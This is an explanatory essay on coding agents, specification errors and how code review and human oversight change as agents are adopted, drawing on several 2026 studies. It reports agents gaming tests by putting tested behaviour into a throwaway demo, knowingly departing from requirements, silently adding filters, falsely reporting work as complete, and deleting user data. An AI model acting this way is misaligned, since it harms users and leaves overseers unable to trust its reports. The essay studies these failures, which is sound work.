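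One DeepSWE task involved replacing the items of a list in reverse order. An agent's code overwrote the list while still reading from it, so reversing 1, 2, 3 in place would give 1, 2, 1. In the official tests, the new values always came from a separate list, so the bug never showed up. A programmer who read the code might well have spotted it.

Agents can also pass the tests without building what the user asked for. In the experiments in *Building to the Test* (2026), users asked for a software library, meaning code for other programs to use. When the agent could run the tests as it worked, it put the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. Without access to the tests, it built too little of the library.

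On new projects with requests that give little detail, better requirements would prevent the most failures, but many ordinary mistakes would remain for someone reading the code to catch.

### Learning the requirements by writing the code

Programmers sometimes learn requirements only after they start writing code, because writing it forces them to settle details that nobody has thought about, and they can ask about each one. Someone writing the shop's refund function by hand will eventually face the rounding question that arose from the formal rules, and will ask the accounts department. Whoever answers may add that the function shouldn't pay out on cancelled orders.

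An agent that reaches the same line may round to the nearest cent and carry on. Rounding is probably the right choice, but the conversation with accounts doesn't happen. An agent that takes over the coding could therefore remove one of the ways people find specification errors, even if it makes no more mistakes than a programmer.

Some evidence suggests that agents silently fill gaps in their instructions. In Stack Overflow's *Black box AI drift*, one developer describes asking an agent for a simple rule to flag a problem in code wherever it occurred. Without saying so, the agent added an elaborate filter that hid some of the results. The developer noticed only because an unfamiliar name scrolled past. According to the essay, designers and developers negotiated such decisions openly before AI.

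Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, found that agents knowingly departed from stated requirements. In one task, an agent had to write a function for a program that converts data field by field. When some fields failed to convert, the function had to repair them with new data while preserving the good ones. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which was correct, but then chose to merge everything, which could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

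A programmer with the same doubt might have mentioned it to someone, so Wang and Zhang had the agent report such decisions before it wrote any code. When they asked directly, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 43.4 percent of 113 tasks, the same as before. They then presented the request as coming from the project's maintainers, who might want to revise the task description, and had the agent check each choice it reported against the original task. The score rose to 49.6 percent. The difference is only seven tasks, from single runs, but it suggests that agents detect some of the gaps they fill and don't treat them as worth reporting.

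Other evidence suggests that models often meet requirements they don't fully state when asked. After questioning the client in SWE-Clar, each model took a written test on the requirements. Luna gave incomplete answers on 227 of the 512 requirements, yet its code met about four-fifths of those. For example, it never mentioned what should happen when a search finds nothing, but its program correctly returned an empty list. Li and colleagues suggest that agents may work out some requirements while coding, much as programmers do.

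However, the agents completed fewer projects when they could alternate between coding and questioning the client than when they asked all their questions first. Luna's completion rate fell from 49 to 26 percent, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39 to 13 percent. The researchers tentatively suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers.

Such a conversation won't uncover every requirement, because clients don't mention them all at the start. In the original Upwork conversations, about 69 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came up later. The records don't show when coding began, so nobody can tell how many came up because a freelancer ran into a problem or a client tried an early version.

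*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes two signals that an agent should ask someone. The first is an unusual case, constructed before release, for which two reasonable readings of the requirements give different results. The second is a case that comes up in use and isn't covered by earlier guidance. An agent that tried awkward prices would find the rounding question through the first signal. The double refund is harder to catch because the written rules plainly grant it, so even an agent trained to ask questions might see nothing to ask about.

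## What developers correct in real sessions, and what a rising share of specification errors means

Experiments that delete requirements show that agents can miss unstated intent, but they can't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied this question through complaints developers made while using agents.

### 16,118 complaints

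The study, published in May 2026, covers 20,574 sessions in 1,639 code repositories. Most came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with an agent as text files, which some developers publish along with their code. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers agreed to share. Some developers worked with the agent in a code editor and others from a terminal, where people tend to hand over larger tasks.

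The researchers had GPT-5.4 read each full session and pick out episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had said or meant. An episode counted only if the developer objected to or corrected the agent's work, and the model had to quote the conversation as evidence. The researchers read 100 of the resulting records and found that some described behaviour no developer had complained about, so they had the model check every record against its evidence. This cut the total from 29,896 to 16,118.

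Two experts then judged 93 percent of a sample of 200 episodes to be genuine. Classifying the episodes was harder. In a sample of 100, the model's labels matched the experts' agreed labels 84 percent of the time for what went wrong, but only 72 percent for the cause. Before discussing the cases, the experts had agreed with each other on the cause in only 65 percent of them.

| What went wrong | All episodes | In an editor | In a terminal |
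|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or a fault in it | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

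The first column adds up to about 130 percent because an episode can have several labels. In one session, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. This episode counts both as a misreading and as doing more than the developer asked.

### How many complaints concern missing intent

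Agents that broke constraints had usually received clear instructions. Some kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, and one turned a small database change into a full migration. The researchers attributed 74 percent of the episodes with broken constraints, or about 28 percent of all episodes, to a failure to follow an instruction.

Misreadings come closer to specification errors, but only when the request left something out. One developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination. The agent made the page load more memes as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. The researchers traced 44.10 percent of misreadings to such underspecified requests. As a share of all episodes, that is

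0.2695 × 0.4410 = 0.119, or about 12 percent.

Underspecified requests led to other kinds of problems too, and caused 15 percent of episodes in total. Developers complained nearly twice as often about the agent ignoring instructions as about gaps in their own requests.

The boundary between the two is blurry, though. In one of the study's examples of a broken constraint, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without passwords. The agent's change to the cloud configuration destroyed the existing user data, and its next plan would have deleted the data again. According to the study, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss became visible. The first deletion looks more like a specification error, because the developer apparently hadn't thought it necessary to tell the agent to keep the users.

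### What changed as agents improved

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes fell by roughly 0.8 per 100 developer messages each month. Some of this decline may reflect the greater use of terminal sessions late in the period, since they had fewer episodes per message.

The mix of complaints changed too. Broken constraints and false reports grew as a share of episodes, while faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested work shrank. Each of the five shares moved in the same direction in editor sessions as in terminal sessions. The researchers don't list misread intent among the shares that grew or shrank.

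This supports only half of the argument that people should move outward. Faulty code became a smaller share of developers' complaints, as that argument predicts, but there is no sign that unstated intent took its place. A broken constraint is closer to an implementation error, because the developer had already stated the rule. Developers who stop reading code so they can write fuller specifications may give the agent more rules that it can break.

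False reports are a separate problem that makes both kinds of error harder to catch. One developer asked an agent to check a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were complete, but when the developer tried the feature, it failed because the database lacked a required column. A developer who no longer reads the code depends heavily on the agent's reports.

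Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for writing code that passes tests and for appearing to finish the job, while it is harder to measure whether they obey a developer's constraints and report honestly. If so, errors are moving to areas without tight checks, of which unstated intent is only one.

### Errors nobody complained about

The double refund would not have appeared in this study. The developer saw four tests pass and had no reason to object, so the session would look successful in the log. The violations in DevIntent would not have appeared either, because they all passed the stated test.

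Developers also correct some errors without comment. Tang and colleagues expect the logs to miss many minor coding faults that people fixed in the editor, whereas developers are more likely to reply when an agent breaks a constraint. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that only 44 percent of agent-written code survived into the versions that developers saved to their projects. Agents presumably replaced some of the rest at the developer's request, but developers could also have deleted or rewritten code without saying so.

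These gaps can distort the shares badly. Suppose agents break 20 constraints and make 20 specification errors, and developers notice 80 percent of the broken constraints but only 20 percent of the specification errors. The logs would contain 16 complaints about constraints and four about specifications. Specification errors would appear to make up 20 percent of the total when they make up half. Coding faults missing from the logs would push the figure the other way, so the true share could be well above or below the study's 12 percent.

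The falling rate of complaints is also ambiguous, because it could mean that agents are improving or that developers are checking less. Once Willison stopped reading routine code, for example, he could no longer object to what was in it.

Developers limited much of the damage by objecting. In about 90 percent of episodes, the only damage was lost effort and trust. But where the log showed that someone had fixed the problem, the developer had to object first in 91 percent of cases, and the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3 percent. Tang and colleagues warn that this protection will be hard to sustain as people give agents longer tasks and watch them less.

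### How a share can rise without any new errors

Suppose somebody did manage to count every error and found that specification errors had risen from 20 to 71 percent of the total. It would be natural to conclude that agents had become much worse at understanding what people want, but the numbers could look like this:

| | Implementation errors | Specification errors | Specification share |
|---|---|---|---|
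| Older agent, 100 changes | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Newer agent, 100 changes | 2 | 5 | 71% |
| Newer agent, 200 changes | 4 | 10 | 71% |
| Newer agent, 400 changes | 8 | 20 | 71% |

In the first two rows, the newer agent makes the same number of specification errors as the older one. Their share rises only because most of the implementation errors are gone.

If *i* and *s* are the numbers of implementation and specification errors per change, and *N* is the number of changes, then

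specification share = *s* ÷ (*i* + *s*)

number of specification errors = *N* × *s*.

The share of specification errors doesn't depend on *N*, and their number doesn't depend on *i*, so either can rise sharply while the other stays the same.

The last two rows show what happens when the team also makes more changes. With twice as many changes, it has twice as many specification errors, even though the agent still misunderstands 5 requests in 100. Doubling is realistic, because the number of pull requests on GitHub more than doubled in half a year. The accounts department would see twice as many wrong refunds and might reasonably complain that things were getting worse. The team would still have fewer errors overall, 14 instead of 25. The total would exceed 25 only if the number of changes grew more than 3.6-fold (25 ÷ 7).

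The share is also a poor guide to where people should direct their effort. At the costs in the earlier example, spending $20 to read one of the older agent's changes prevents $200 of expected losses. Reading one of the newer agent's changes prevents only $20, so it just breaks even. If a conversation with the accounts department catches half of the specification errors, which cost $2,000 each, it prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $50 of expected losses per change with either agent.

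In this example, attention should shift from reading code to asking about intent because reading code has become less valuable. Asking about intent is worth as much as before, and if the conversation costs less than $50, a team that skipped it was already making a mistake when people wrote all the code.

The example assumes that *s* stays the same, which nobody has established. It could rise if agents settle questions that a programmer would have taken to the accounts department, or fall if quick prototypes reveal more of those questions. The share of specification errors could rise in either case.

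Software engineers ran into the same difficulty before coding agents existed. In the mailing-list discussion *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, Jones (2016) imagined one project with 70 percent of its defects in requirements and another with 30 percent. Both could have the same number of requirements defects. If each had 21, for example, the first would have nine coding defects and the second would have 49. The second project's percentage is lower only because it has more coding defects.

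### Old estimates of where defects come from

Long before agents wrote code, many engineers believed that most defects were specification errors. Berry writes in *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software* that 50 to 85 percent of lifetime defects in deployed software come from missing, wrong or unnecessary requirements. If this is right, a figure of 71 percent today would not be surprising.

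Berry uses the range to argue against programming before anyone knows what the customer wants. If 10 percent of the code later has to change, and each change costs ten times as much as writing that code correctly would have, the changes cost as much as the whole first version. Berry expects AI-written code to make the problem worse because the people correcting it have to study unfamiliar code first.

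The evidence for the range is thin. Berry cites five works: two versions of a paper Berry co-wrote in 2023, books from 1981 and 1988, and an article from 2014. *Distribution of Requirements Defects* (Berry, 2021), a set of lecture slides, also reports a count from one company's list of defects. Berry traced 129 of the 134 defects to missing requirements and five to faulty implementation. Missing requirements account for 96 percent, well above the top of the range.

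A result like this depends heavily on what counts as a missing requirement. One engineer might call the patches' failure to convert Django's numeric password to text a coding mistake, while another might say that nobody had written down that a password could be a number. By the second engineer's rule, almost any unhandled case is a requirements defect. Tang and colleagues' experts shared a set of definitions and still disagreed about causes a third of the time.

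One of the earliest empirical studies contains a much lower figure. Bell and Thayer's 1976 paper *Software Requirements* covers work at the defence contractor TRW, including a missile-defence system with a specification of about 2,500 pages. Bell and Thayer had no doubt that requirements mattered, since two reviews of that specification had turned up 972 separate problems. But they cite a TRW study of errors found in code, in which at most about 12 percent of the errors came from requirements and escaped notice until testing.

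The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because they count different things. Careful reviewers had already removed many requirements problems before testing began, and Bell and Thayer expected less disciplined projects to have more trouble. Berry's range covers the whole life of the software, including the years when customers discover requirements nobody wrote down. Tang and colleagues' figure, also about 12 percent, likewise comes from an early stage, when a developer has just seen the agent's work.

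Another popular figure is that 56 percent of defects originate in requirements. An IBM paper cites two authors who were quoting the consultant Tom DeMarco, while QRA Corp credits another consultant, James Martin. Both companies sell requirements tools. The IBM paper also cites one US Air Force project in which 41 percent of errors came from requirements and 28 percent from the design of the program's logic.

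Figures for the cost of these defects have a similar history. Berry tried to find a widely cited IBM study of how much more it costs to fix an error later, but could trace it only to a 1992 textbook that credited IBM course notes from 1981. More recent data suggest a smaller increase. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* (Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, 2016) analysed 588 requirements defects from a 4.5-year automotive project at Bosch. In Berry's table of estimates, a requirements error found in testing cost 6.7 times as much to fix in that project as one found at the start, compared with 50 times in Boehm's 1981 figures.

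### What the CHAOS reports measured

The best-known evidence that requirements are to blame comes from the CHAOS reports by the Standish Group, a research firm. The author of the O'Reilly essay about the bus app recalls them as large-scale data confirming that the most expensive defects come from misunderstood or missing requirements. The essay also cites a 2006 book that attributes about half of security defects to design flaws, which the author treats as violations of intent. But a design can also be a bad way of meeting a written requirement.

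The Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1995) asked 365 IT executives why projects ran late, went over budget or delivered less than planned. The most common answers were lack of user input (12.8 percent), incomplete requirements (12.3 percent) and changing requirements (11.8 percent), which together make up 37 percent of responses. The survey collected opinions and did not count defects, and changing requirements can delay a project even when its code has no defects. Executives may also find it easier to blame the requirements than their own planning.

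A column in Communications of the ACM also questions the sample. Standish described asking executives to "share failure stories", which would make a high failure rate unsurprising. Researchers who asked Standish how it had gathered its data could not find out. The column compares the report to a 1980s US government study that people cited for years as proof of a software crisis, until somebody reread it and noticed that it covered only projects already known to be failing.

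*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) criticises Standish's definition of success. Standish counted a project as successful if it met its original estimates of cost, time and features, so a manager could improve the success rate by estimating more cautiously. When the researchers applied Standish's definitions to 1,211 real projects, the resulting figures did not reflect how those projects had gone.

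These last two criticisms are about how often projects fail, so they don't refute the executives' view that poor requirements are a common cause of failure. But given these criticisms, there is little reason to treat the reports as a measurement of where errors arise.

Without a reliable figure from before agents, nobody can say how far they have changed the share of specification errors. A good comparison would count both kinds of error per change in the same teams, before and after they adopted agents. It would also have to cover the months after release, because an error like the double refund may not show up until a customer cancels an order.

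## Where developers' time goes after agents arrive

Effort is easier to track than errors because developers' tools record when they save code, comment on a change or close a task. The largest study of these records found that companies did less coding and more reviewing after adopting agents. The records show much less about how reviewers use that time, or whether anyone spends more time working out what customers want.

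### Companies that adopted agents at different times

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies track their engineering teams' activity. Jellyfish combines GitHub activity with personnel records, calendars, logs of AI use and data from Jira, where teams list tasks and mark them as resolved. The paper's November 2026 revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies between January 2021 and August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

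Comparing companies that use agents with companies that don't would be misleading, because early adopters may have been growing faster anyway. Chen and Stratton compare *changes* instead, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose company A adopts agents in March and company B in September. Between February and June, monthly pull requests per developer rise from 10 to 15 at A and from 10 to 11 at B. B's increase is an estimate of what would have happened at A without agents, so the estimated effect is

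(15 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 4 pull requests per developer.

The design is *staggered* because companies adopt agents on many different dates, and each can serve as a comparison until it adopts them itself.

The method assumes that A and B would have followed similar paths if neither had adopted agents. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing out that buying software involves security checks, legal approval and small trials, which take much longer at some companies than at others for reasons that plausibly have nothing to do with growth. This is reasonable, but the assumption would fail if A had bought agents because it had a big release coming up, since A would then have written more code anyway.

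The estimates average over everyone at a company, including people who never use the agent, so the effect on those who do is probably larger.

### Less coding and more reviewing

The table compares the August version of the paper, which covers 718 companies up to March 2026, with the November revision. The August figures for reviews and comments come from Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), and the November figures come from Woodruff.

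| Change after adopting agents | August version | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | Small rise, not significant | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

A Jira issue counts as resolved once the code is in use, so resolved issues are the closest of these measures to finished work. In the August version, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each issue would take an engineer and found no sign that issues had become bigger. But the number of resolved issues doesn't measure the quality of the work. The shop's refund function would count as one resolved issue, and fixing the double refund later would count as another.

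The August version ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent in resolved issues, but the November estimate is higher. The November version adds five months of data on newer agents, which may explain the difference, though it also covers fewer companies. Older AI assistants, which suggest code as the developer types, had no clear effect on resolved issues in either version.

Chen and Stratton estimate that companies put 22.7 percent less labour into coding and 43.4 percent more into review. In the August version, they found no significant change in staff numbers and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment, though their estimate for engineers alone was much less precise. Most of the change therefore probably happened within existing teams, as people who had mainly written code did more reviewing. Pipeline Mag reports that the share of workers who review anything rose by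 14 percent.

The longer review times are a poor measure of this effort. The 56.1 percent figure is the increase in the time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved, and for part of that time the code is waiting for someone to look at it. That wait grew by 59.9 percent. The active part of the review, after somebody had started, grew by 58.5 percent, but even this can't be all work. If it were, and reviewers handled all the extra pull requests, their total effort would have more than doubled:

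1.357 × 1.585 = 2.15.

Chen and Stratton estimate a much smaller rise, 43.4 percent, so "active" review presumably includes long stretches when the reviewer is doing something else or waiting for a revision.

Pull requests did not get significantly bigger in the August version, so longer changes don't explain the longer reviews. However, the share of pull requests in which reviewers asked for changes rose from 13 to about 25 percent. Pipeline Mag concludes that agents submit worse drafts than people did. This fits METR's finding that maintainers would refuse many patches that pass the tests, but worse drafts aren't the only explanation. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated code caused outages, the engineer's company began requiring a senior colleague to approve all such code. A rule like that slows down the approval of good code too.

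The same engineer worked on a project where only one person could approve changes, and that person reviewed the engineer's code about once a week. Hiring more reviewers would not quickly solve this. In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8 percent of reviews, so a team's review capacity depends on how many people know each part of its system. Most of the companies had bought AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

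Two days before writing about these results, Woodruff had published an essay arguing that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp when the amount of code triples, and that teams using AI ship software that breaks more. The results led Woodruff to withdraw both claims as descriptions of these companies, because review had become slower and involved more comments, and bug reports per developer had not changed significantly.

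Woodruff cautions that companies that pay to have their engineering analysed are probably more disciplined than most, and that Jira bug reports are a poor proxy for the number of serious failures. Still, the evidence from the companies in the study suggests that human judgment is concentrated at review and that people haven't stopped looking. It can't show that the longer reviews catch more errors.

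### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar loss between coding and finished software among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. The tools fell into three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. The table shows their estimates for developers who adopted all three.

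| Activity | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The amount of code increased seventeenfold, while releases increased by 30 percent. Part of the gap comes from counting lines, because an agent can produce thousands of them without doing anything useful. But most of the increase in pull requests didn't carry over to releases either.

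The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. However, anything else that changed on GitHub during the year could look like an effect of AI. As a check, they repeated the analysis for coding tools without AI. They also found that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption.

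Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. More code leads to more pull requests only if people do the work of turning one into the other, and the same is true of pull requests and releases. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how well one input can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other at all, just as a bus company that buys a second bus carries no more passengers until it hires a second driver. The higher the elasticity, the more easily additional AI output can make up for a shortage of people. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which is close to the bus company's situation.

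A simple version of the mathematics shows how strong a limit this is. Let *A* be the amount of work arriving from the stage before, *H* the human effort and *Y* the stage's output. If both ingredients have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

*Y* = [0.5 × *A*^(−3) + 0.5 × *H*^(−3)]^(−1/3).

At the start, *A*, *H* and *Y* all equal 1. If *A* doubles and people work no more than before, output rises by 21 percent. If *A* grows tenfold, output rises by 26 percent, and further increases in *A* add almost nothing. The next stage then receives 26 percent more work, but with the same human effort its output rises by only 10 percent. The equal weights are illustrative. In the fuller model, agents can also automate part of the later stages, which helps explain why real releases rose more than in this example. Autocomplete increased releases by 10 percent, and agents working alongside the developer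 increased them by 20 percent.

The estimate of 0.25 is weaker evidence of a human bottleneck than it may appear, because the researchers inferred it from how quickly the gains shrink. If the gains shrank for some other reason, the model would still produce a low elasticity. For example, a team that releases its software monthly will make 12 releases a year however much code it writes, though each release might contain more. Some of the waiting also doesn't involve people. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated checks for software teams. Check runs had risen by 59 percent overall, but runs on the main version of the code had fallen by 7 percent for the median team. Only 70.8 percent of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years.

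Even if the bottleneck is human, it may not last. In *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, DX asks whether the loss between coding and release is a fundamental limit or a sign that organisations have yet to adapt. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect better AI to be able to address the bottlenecks.

Companies have a strong incentive to speed up review. Woodruff reports a simulation by Chen and Stratton in which software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding. A five-year forecast like this is very uncertain, but a manager who believed it would press for faster reviews. Woodruff points out that a team can get them either by making changes smaller and easier to understand or by letting more changes through automatically. Time to approval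 would fall either way, so a company that watched only that number couldn't tell if anyone still understood the changes.

Demirer and colleagues also tracked new applications after release in Apple's and Google's app stores, Chrome's store for browser extensions, and the software site SourceForge. The number of new applications had increased since mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four, and a growing share failed to find even a modest audience. The new applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't separate these explanations. Some may also work well but do something few people want, in which case faster code review would not have helped.

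### Faster merges in public projects

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) compares agents' pull requests with people's in public GitHub projects from about May 2025. Agents' pull requests were more likely to be merged without any review, although this became steadily less common. Their median time to merge was also shorter in every month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests merged sooner, but the overall difference was negligible.

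This is consistent with the longer reviews at Jellyfish's customers. The studies of public projects compare agents' changes with people's over the same period, whereas Chen and Stratton compare all of a company's changes before and after it adopts agents. For example, if approval used to take 10 hours and now takes 14 for an agent's change and 18 for a person's, agents' changes are approved sooner than people's, but both take longer than before. Developers may also give agents the simpler tasks, and somebody working alone on a public project can merge an agent's change without asking anyone.

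Review times can rise in an organisation even as more changes skip review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work. Faros studied 22,000 developers, comparing the periods when their organisations used AI least and most. In the period of heaviest use, median time in review was 441.5 percent higher, and the number of pull requests merged without any review was 31.3 percent higher. The comparison has no equivalent of company B, so these increases could partly reflect changes that had nothing to do with AI. Some of the increase in unreviewed merges may also reflect a larger number of pull requests overall. But a team with a long review queue has a reason to let some changes skip it, and those changes aren't counted in the average review time.

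### What counts as review

GitLab, which sells tools for managing software development, surveyed 1,528 software professionals, and 85 percent agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck "from writing code to reviewing and validating it", according to IT Brew. The question combines verification with validation, so the result doesn't show how respondents divide their time between the two.

Activity logs have the same limitation. Suppose a reviewer comments twice on the refund function, first to point out that the shop already has a function for counting days, and then to ask what happens if the customer has cancelled. Only the second comment could have prevented the double refund, but both count equally in the average number of comments per pull request, and the reviewer could request changes because of either one.

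The 43.4 percent increase in review labour could therefore come from checking code, questioning its purpose, or both. That figure is consistent with both Osmani's worry that reviewers get stuck in a queue and his prediction that judgment moves to the purpose of the software. Researchers could learn more by sorting a sample of review comments from before and after adoption by subject. More questions like the one about cancelled orders would be evidence that reviewers were paying more attention to intent, while more comments about duplicated code would suggest that they were mostly cleaning up after agents.

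Developers do much of their overseeing of an agent before there is a pull request to comment on. They describe the task, read the agent's plan, approve or refuse commands, interrupt when something looks wrong and try out the result. Attention to one step is a poor predictor of attention to another, as the survey by Wu and colleagues showed for reading code and approving actions. Interruptions matter because the agents that Tang and colleagues studied rarely corrected themselves unprompted.

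Checking already took up much of this hidden time before agents arrived. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, spent 22 percent of their time evaluating its suggestions and 14 percent writing new code. GitHub's records would not distinguish these activities, because both end in saved code. With an agent, a developer might spend an hour explaining how refunds should work, reading the agent's plan and pointing out that it omits cancelled orders. If the hour ends with a commit, an estimate based on those records could count it as coding, even though most of it went into the specification.

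Newer tools may leave even fewer records of review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* describes Delta, a tool from the software company Zed in which developers write, review and merge changes within a conversation with an agent, without opening a pull request. Even if a pull request exists, it doesn't record reviews done in Delta. Some projects have turned off pull requests entirely, so no new sample of pull requests includes them. A study of pull requests might therefore find less reviewing when developers had only moved it elsewhere.

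### Whether developers spend more time on requirements

Requirements work could have grown substantially since agents arrived without much effect on the logs. A talk with the accounts department about cancelled orders might appear in Jellyfish's data as a calendar entry if somebody scheduled it, but a talk in a corridor wouldn't appear at all. The hours Ng spent rethinking his daughter's typing game would be equally hard to find.

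Chen and Stratton's *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* is the most direct attempt to look for such a change. It examined the text of about 17 million Jira issues from 500 companies. A language model labelled one percent of the issues by type of work and skills required, and the researchers trained a smaller model on those labels to classify the rest. They called a task *AI-exposed* if it relied on coding and needed little knowledge of the company, which would include reorganising code but not administrative or security work.

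Before companies adopted AI tools, 54 percent of a worker's monthly tasks were AI-exposed, and adoption raised that share by one percentage point. AI-exposed tasks were less likely than others to require collaboration or what the researchers call executive skill, which includes planning, foresight and making decisions in unclear situations. Chen and Stratton conclude that the tools increased the demand for code and did not move engineers towards higher-level work.

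This is evidence against the claim that judgment moves outward, but it comes from an earlier period, when the companies had adopted Copilot and Cursor as interactive assistants. Chen and Stratton caution that agents working on their own may have very different effects. The study also counts tasks, not hours. Suppose a team has 54 coding tasks and 46 others, each taking four hours, so coding takes up 54 percent of its time. If AI then cuts each coding task to three hours and the team takes on 55 coding tasks and 45 others, coding's share of the tasks rises by one point, as in the study, but its share of the time drops to 48 percent.

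Interviews can reveal changes that logs don't record. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers conducted 66 interviews about how AI was changing work at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. However, the interviews covered many kinds of businesses and did not measure how much time developers spend on requirements.

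By Chen and Stratton's November estimates, developers may have some time for such work, depending on how they divided their weeks before agents arrived. If someone spent 24 hours a week coding and six reviewing, a 22.7 percent fall in coding and a 43.4 percent rise in review would free nearly three hours. With 20 hours of coding and ten of reviewing, the same changes would free only about 12 minutes. Even a developer with three free hours might spend them with the accounts department, attend more meetings or go home earlier.

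## Whether the people who check still catch errors

Companies that adopted agents put more labour into review, but research on automation gives some reason to doubt that the extra effort catches more errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) traces this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*. Bainbridge argued that when a machine takes over routine work, the person who used to do it becomes a supervisor and loses the experience needed to step in when the machine fails. Later researchers found evidence of automation complacency, and that the more a machine does by itself, the harder it is for people to follow what it is doing or take over.

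This suggests that developers who use coding agents could lose both attention and skill. Their attention might fade within an afternoon as the agent keeps succeeding. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 AI users, one of whom described examining an AI's work at first, then handing over the task "once I know it is doing a good job". Skill would take months or years to fade, which makes its loss much harder to study.

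### An experiment with planted defects

Dissanayake and colleagues then had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct for two tasks, and for two it had an obvious fault that made the automated checks fail. For the other two it had a silent defect, which the checks missed. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

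One result was unusable, which left 71 silent defects. Participants fixed 28 of them, or 39 percent.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping bookings for a room | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Left people out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
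| Put a waiting list in order | Used a person's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

A different set of six defects could easily have produced a different overall figure. The defect that almost everybody missed came from writing "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than". The refund function's day-30 error was the same kind of mistake, and the inner loop caught it only because the developer had thought to write a test for day 30.

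All six defects broke requirements in the task description, which participants could reopen at any time, so they could have found each one by comparing the code with the text. Unstated requirements are probably harder to check, since a reviewer of the refund function had no sentence about cancelled orders to compare it with. But the participants knew nothing about the business beyond the description, and someone from accounts might have spotted the double refund at once.

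### Feeling sure and being right

Participants rated their confidence that each solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained (79 percent), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through the experiment, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 before this feedback to 4.09 after it.

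Participants judged their own thoroughness better. Sixteen of them fixed one silent defect but missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect. To decide which approvals to look at again, a team might do better to ask reviewers how carefully they checked the change compared with their usual practice than to ask whether they are sure.

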